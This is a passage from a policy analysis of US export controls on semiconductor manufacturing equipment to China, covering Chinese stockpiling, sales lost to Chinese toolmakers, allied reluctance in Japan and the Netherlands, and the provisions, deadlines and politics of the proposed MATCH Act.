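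Two other causes raised sales for US and foreign toolmakers alike. Chinese factories stockpiled machines before expected controls, and in July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM told investors that purchases would probably fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. A Lam Research executive described similar stocking the following month. China was also building many factories for older types of chip, and most machines for these factories needed no licence from any of the three governments. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024) connects this construction with the growth in China's equipment imports in 2023. The two causes probably explain most of the growth in Japanese exports, which reached $3.32 billion in the first quarter of 2024, 82% more than a year earlier.

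### Losses to Chinese toolmakers

The evidence that US companies lost sales to Chinese competitors is stronger than the evidence that they lost them to allied ones. Revenue at China's ten largest toolmakers rose 39% in the first half of 2023. Naura, one of the two leading companies, grew by about 50% over the whole year, and its rival AMEC by 32%. Reinsch and colleagues give the most specific example of a US toolmaker losing its position, citing a press report that AMEC held 24% of the Chinese market for one type of etching equipment in October 2022 and expected to reach 60% soon, as Lam Research's sales in China fell sharply.

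The Federal Reserve study also suggests that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers largely with Chinese ones. After being listed, a company formed roughly 50% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable companies did. Its total number of suppliers hardly changed, but the proportion that were Chinese rose by about a third. These figures count suppliers, not money spent, and again cover many industries.

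China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking equipment before the broad US export controls of 2022. A 2015 government roadmap called for domestic companies to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre production before 2020, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Some US companies told Reinsch and colleagues that officials were also instructing Chinese factories to buy most of their equipment from an approved list of domestic suppliers. A factory under such instructions might turn down a US machine even if the US company needed no licence to sell it.

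Matching controls from Japan and the Netherlands would not stop this substitution and could speed it up, as could the US servicing limits that SIA criticised. In April 2024, a YMTC investor told the Financial Times that the company uses Chinese equipment if it works, otherwise buys from any country except the United States, and if that fails, develops the machine with a Chinese supplier. If Japan and the Netherlands block their toolmakers' sales, YMTC has more reason to pay for development with Chinese suppliers.

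CSIS's Allen gave a reason to doubt that this effect would be large. The 2022 US controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American components and expertise, and research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew more slowly after 2021 than before, though still fast. If allies withheld their components and expertise too, Chinese toolmakers would have more customers but would find the machines harder to build. Allen also said the slowdown might instead have come from stockpiling of foreign machines, which would have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones, and that the data could not show which explanation was right.

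### After the stockpiling

In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in December 2025, Allen argued that the controls had changed what China bought but probably not overall demand for equipment. China bought fewer advanced machines and more machines for older chips, while the advanced machines went to factories in places like Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If so, US toolmakers recovered some of their lost Chinese sales elsewhere. Crosignani and colleagues found no such recovery, but they counted customers, and a toolmaker can sell more machines to a Taiwanese factory it already supplies without adding a customer.

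The company figures in Allen's 2024 study end while Chinese factories were still absorbing their stockpiles, so the accounts for 2025 and 2026 are a better test of lasting damage than those of the boom years, provided they are compared with total Chinese spending. A fall in US revenue alone would not show whether competitors had taken the business, because sales would also drop if Chinese factories simply stopped stockpiling. In the invented example, if the Chinese market shrank back to $10 billion and US companies kept their new 40% share, they would earn $4 billion, a fifth less than at the start.

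## Should allies be persuaded or compelled to match US controls?

Washington cannot change Japanese or Dutch law, but it can offer the two governments something in return for matching US controls, or apply US law to the machines their companies make. The Biden administration tried both. In April 2026, members of Congress proposed a law that would require the second approach if diplomacy had not succeeded by a fixed date.

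### An incentive to match

On 6 September 2024, BIS issued a rule that gave allies an incentive to match US controls. The rule required a licence to export certain advanced items to any country, including allies. These items included masks for EUV lithography and the production technology for gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers are adopting for their most advanced chips. Under a new exception, License Exception Implemented Export Controls, US companies can ship an item without individual licences to a country that has adopted comparable controls on it.

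A US company needs a licence to send an EUV mask to a chip factory in Japan, although officials presume approval for close allies. Once Japan controls the same masks, the company can ship them without a licence, because Japan then also checks whether they go on to China.

In comments dated 5 November 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) commended BIS for harmonising its controls with those of allies and called the exception part of a "new, flexible regulatory framework". But it asked BIS to drop the worldwide licence requirement for EUV masks. Similar EUV items needed a licence only for Macau and a group of countries that includes China, and SIA saw no reason to treat masks more strictly. An exemption rewards an ally for matching US controls only if the licence requirement would otherwise apply to it, so SIA's request would have removed that incentive for EUV masks.

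The incentive is small. It saves paperwork on licences that officials would probably grant anyway, and it helps an ally buy from the United States. It doesn't make up for the sales to China that Tokyo Electron or ASML would lose under stricter controls, and those lost sales are the main cost of matching the US rules on machines.

### What allied governments can do, and why they hesitate

Japan and the Netherlands could do part of what Washington wants under their existing laws. Both could add more machines to their export control lists, as they have done before, and refuse more licences. Restricting unlisted machines and servicing is harder, because the existing catch-all powers concern weapons of mass destruction.

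Japan and the Netherlands would both have to defend stricter controls at home. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency, and China benefits from a split between the allies, but other outlets reported the same position. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the Dutch view that the US proposal goes too far and would hurt European industry. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his country would always make its own decisions on export controls (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026).

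The toolmakers' sales are a second reason. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's net sales, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), which also cites a JP Morgan estimate that the proposed US law could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Japan may have at least as much to lose, since China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales had earlier reached 43%.

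Allied governments must also consider China's response. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of the proposed law, notes that China has retaliated quickly against earlier US trade measures and could restrict rare earths again. A US law might give the Dutch and Japanese governments some protection from retaliation, because either could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice. But a government that said this would also be admitting that Washington sets its export policy.

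### Extending US law to foreign machines

Washington's main tool for compelling allies is the foreign direct product rule. If Washington applied it to a Japanese etching machine made with US technology, the machine's maker would need a US licence to sell it to China even if Japan required none.

Compulsion works only while the foreign company depends on US technology. A toolmaker can escape the rule by replacing its American parts and software, so the rule gives it a reason to replace them. SIA's 2023 warning that overseas customers would look elsewhere applies here, since foreign toolmakers are customers of US component makers. A toolmaker that redesigns a machine for China may not want to keep a second version with American parts for everyone else. US suppliers could then lose sales of components for machines that were never going to China.

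How quickly foreign companies could escape US controls by removing US technology depends on how much they have to remove. The House version of the proposed law would make escape difficult by covering foreign machines made with US technology, those with any controlled US content, and those containing chips that officials presume were designed or made with US software or equipment. A Japanese toolmaker could remove every American part and still need a US licence because of an ordinary processor in the control unit. But the further Washington extends its jurisdiction to goods with only a remote American connection, the stronger the allies' objection about sovereignty becomes.

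### The MATCH Act

The proposed law is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026, with cosponsors from both parties (Office of Congressman Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version, S. 4281.

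According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the bill as introduced would stop the sale and servicing of critical chipmaking tools to advanced fabs in China, with an exemption for factories there under US or allied control. The tools include immersion DUV lithography machines and cryogenic etching systems, which etch at very low temperatures. The bill also singled out five Chinese companies: the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and the technology company Huawei.

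The company restrictions would also cover factories that make older chips, such as SMIC's 28-nanometre facilities. Lawmakers feared that companies would buy equipment for such factories and later move it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

Japan, the Netherlands and other suppliers would have 150 days to match the US restrictions. If they did not, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) explained.

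Baumgartner then offered a replacement text, dated 20 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out the following steps:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, US agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese facilities to restrict. Chokepoint equipment is equipment that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The category also includes, at a minimum, machines that already face a presumption of denial.
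2. From the day of enactment, US officials negotiate with every allied country that makes such equipment. They report to Congress on progress within 120 days.
3. Within 240 days, the agencies either certify that all these countries have adopted matching controls or list those that have not. The commerce secretary can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
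4. If the agencies cannot certify, the United States extends its controls to equipment from the listed countries. It can do this directly or by restricting American components for machines bound for China.
5. If an ally later adopts matching controls, Washington may lift the US ones on that country's exports. If the ally then weakens its controls, Washington must reimpose them within 60 days of finding this.

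The replacement no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, but it would still cover any advanced fab they run in China. It covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facilities that were already under US end-user or end-use controls on 1 January 2026. It also covers the facilities of Chinese toolmakers, so a Japanese supplier could not sell them components that fall under the bill's broad US jurisdiction.

The text defines servicing to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. It requires a licence for this work instead of banning it outright. Agencies would have to certify each year that officials review servicing applications under "the same standard", which appears to mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports.

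ChinaTalk found that the House and Senate versions were identical in substance and differed mainly in tone, with the Senate putting more weight on positive incentives. But the deadlines differ. If the law took effect on 1 January 2027, allies would have until 31 May under the original terms and until 29 August under the House replacement, or 28 October with the extension.

The extra months could determine whether an ally can comply. After the understanding of late January 2023, Japan took almost six months to bring its equipment list into force and the Netherlands took about seven, even though neither was attempting end-use controls or limits on servicing. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met the 240-day one, the Netherlands with less than a month to spare. But if US agencies took their full 90 days to publish the new list, allies would again have only 150 days to act on it.

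### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, according to the physics organisation AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the managers of the Senate defence bill planned to include it along with two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website.

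Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the defence bill that month over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter asking congressional leaders to keep the three chip measures in the final version.

By 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act was close to passage but not yet law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, which was the last approval their backers needed. The MATCH Act was very probably one of the three, given the package planned in July. 葉 reported that lawmakers wanted a final vote before the year-end recess. Negotiators had not released the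 final text, so the deadline for allies was uncertain. Press reports in late November and early December still gave it as 150 days, which suggests that the defence bill followed the Senate version.

Neuffer and SIA appear to have made no public statement on the MATCH Act. Neuffer's time at SIA ended that autumn, while the bill was before Congress. The closest statement on record is a September 2025 letter about a different bill, the GAIN AI Act, which dealt with AI chips. In it, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that lawmakers had added the act to the defence bill without committee review and that companies could not comply with the act in practice. Neither complaint establishes a position on the MATCH Act, which deals with machines and was reviewed by a House committee.

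### The bill and SIA's five conditions

In January 2024, SIA set out five conditions for a level playing field, which can still be used to assess the bill. The comparison below uses the House replacement text and assumes that allies adopt the controls themselves.

| SIA's condition | What the House text would require | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Same controlled items | Allies control all equipment on the US chokepoint list, or achieve the same practical effect | Largely |
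| Same licence exceptions | A common exemption for existing foreign-owned factories in China, but no common set of other exceptions | Partly |
| Same licensing policy | A presumption of denial, or the same practical effect | Yes, on paper |
| Same end-user and end-use controls | Controls on advanced fabs, three Chinese chipmakers and Chinese toolmakers, but not on everyone on the Entity List | Partly |
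| "No undercut" rule | No duty to share or respect another government's refusals | No |

The bill partly makes up for the missing fifth condition. Japan could license a machine that the United States had just refused to license, and this would not automatically trigger US action. But if Japan did so regularly, US officials could conclude that it had weakened its controls and reimpose American ones.

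If allies refused to act, the bill would produce more uniform rules than if they cooperated, because US officials would decide on exports of both the American and the Japanese machine. Neither government could then undercut the other. But this would work only if the Japanese company obeyed US law when its own government did not require it to.

The bill also addresses SIA's complaint that American companies carry the burden alone. It would cover toolmakers in South Korea, Taiwan or Israel if they made chokepoint equipment. The commerce secretary could not use the 60-day extension in a way that harmed US companies' technological lead over allied ones. Under another clause, nothing in the bill directs agencies to impose controls that allies do not match in practice.

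The MATCH Act would make it harder to equalise US and allied rules by loosening the American ones, an option that SIA's 2024 filing had left open. A future administration could not relax the covered controls on its own. ChinaTalk described this restriction as close to permanent, but the House text would expire after five years.

### Would compulsion work?

The bill's sponsors rely partly on the argument about lost sales. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) said that stricter US rules had led to "allied companies backfilling U.S. tools". The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The sponsors have a better case on servicing, where US and allied rules clearly differ.

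Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, supports the bill on security grounds, calling it "critical to protecting U.S. and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking". How much it would protect that dominance depends largely on whether Chinese fabs can maintain foreign machines without their manufacturers' help. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this support.

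But most of these engineers are Chinese and were hired in China, so they could work for the fabs directly. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. DUV lithography machines regularly need new lasers, usually from ASML-owned Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might replace these two suppliers, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copied parts for many machines. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools close to good enough for advanced production, but not Chinese lithography tools. The bill would therefore probably do most damage to Chinese chipmaking through ASML.

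Critics in Europe object mainly to the use of compulsion. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies must negotiate export controls with one another rather than impose them, according to 葉. Sjoerdsma's first priority was to get the MATCH Act out of the defence legislation, and ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. The Commission and major EU countries then backed the Dutch, and Brussels considered retaliation, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

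A similar dispute arose in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk replies that the MATCH Act follows years of negotiation, that Japan and the Netherlands already tolerate US jurisdiction when it helps to stop smuggling, and that the bill threatens particular companies, not national security. It expected the bill to matter less to allies than earlier disputes such as the one over Greenland. The talk of retaliation in Brussels makes that look too optimistic, and Sjoerdsma described the issue as sovereignty over national security.

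A more recent case favours the supporters. The Dutch government took over the controls on ASML's less precise immersion machines within a year of BIS claiming jurisdiction over them. A government may prefer running a restriction itself to letting Washington run it. But the timing does not prove that US pressure caused the Dutch decision, and the Dutch kept their case-by-case review. Accepting a presumption of denial and limits on servicing would be a much larger concession.

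The threat also has to be credible. Under the House text, BIS would write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties for breaking them. In principle, the United States could fine a company, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Cutting off ASML would also hurt the United States, because American chipmakers depend on its EUV machines and no other company makes them. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum. When European officials complained about the bill, the White House told them it was Congress's initiative, according to an unnamed official cited by 葉. If allies conclude that the White House does not want to enforce the law, they have less reason to change their rules before the deadline.
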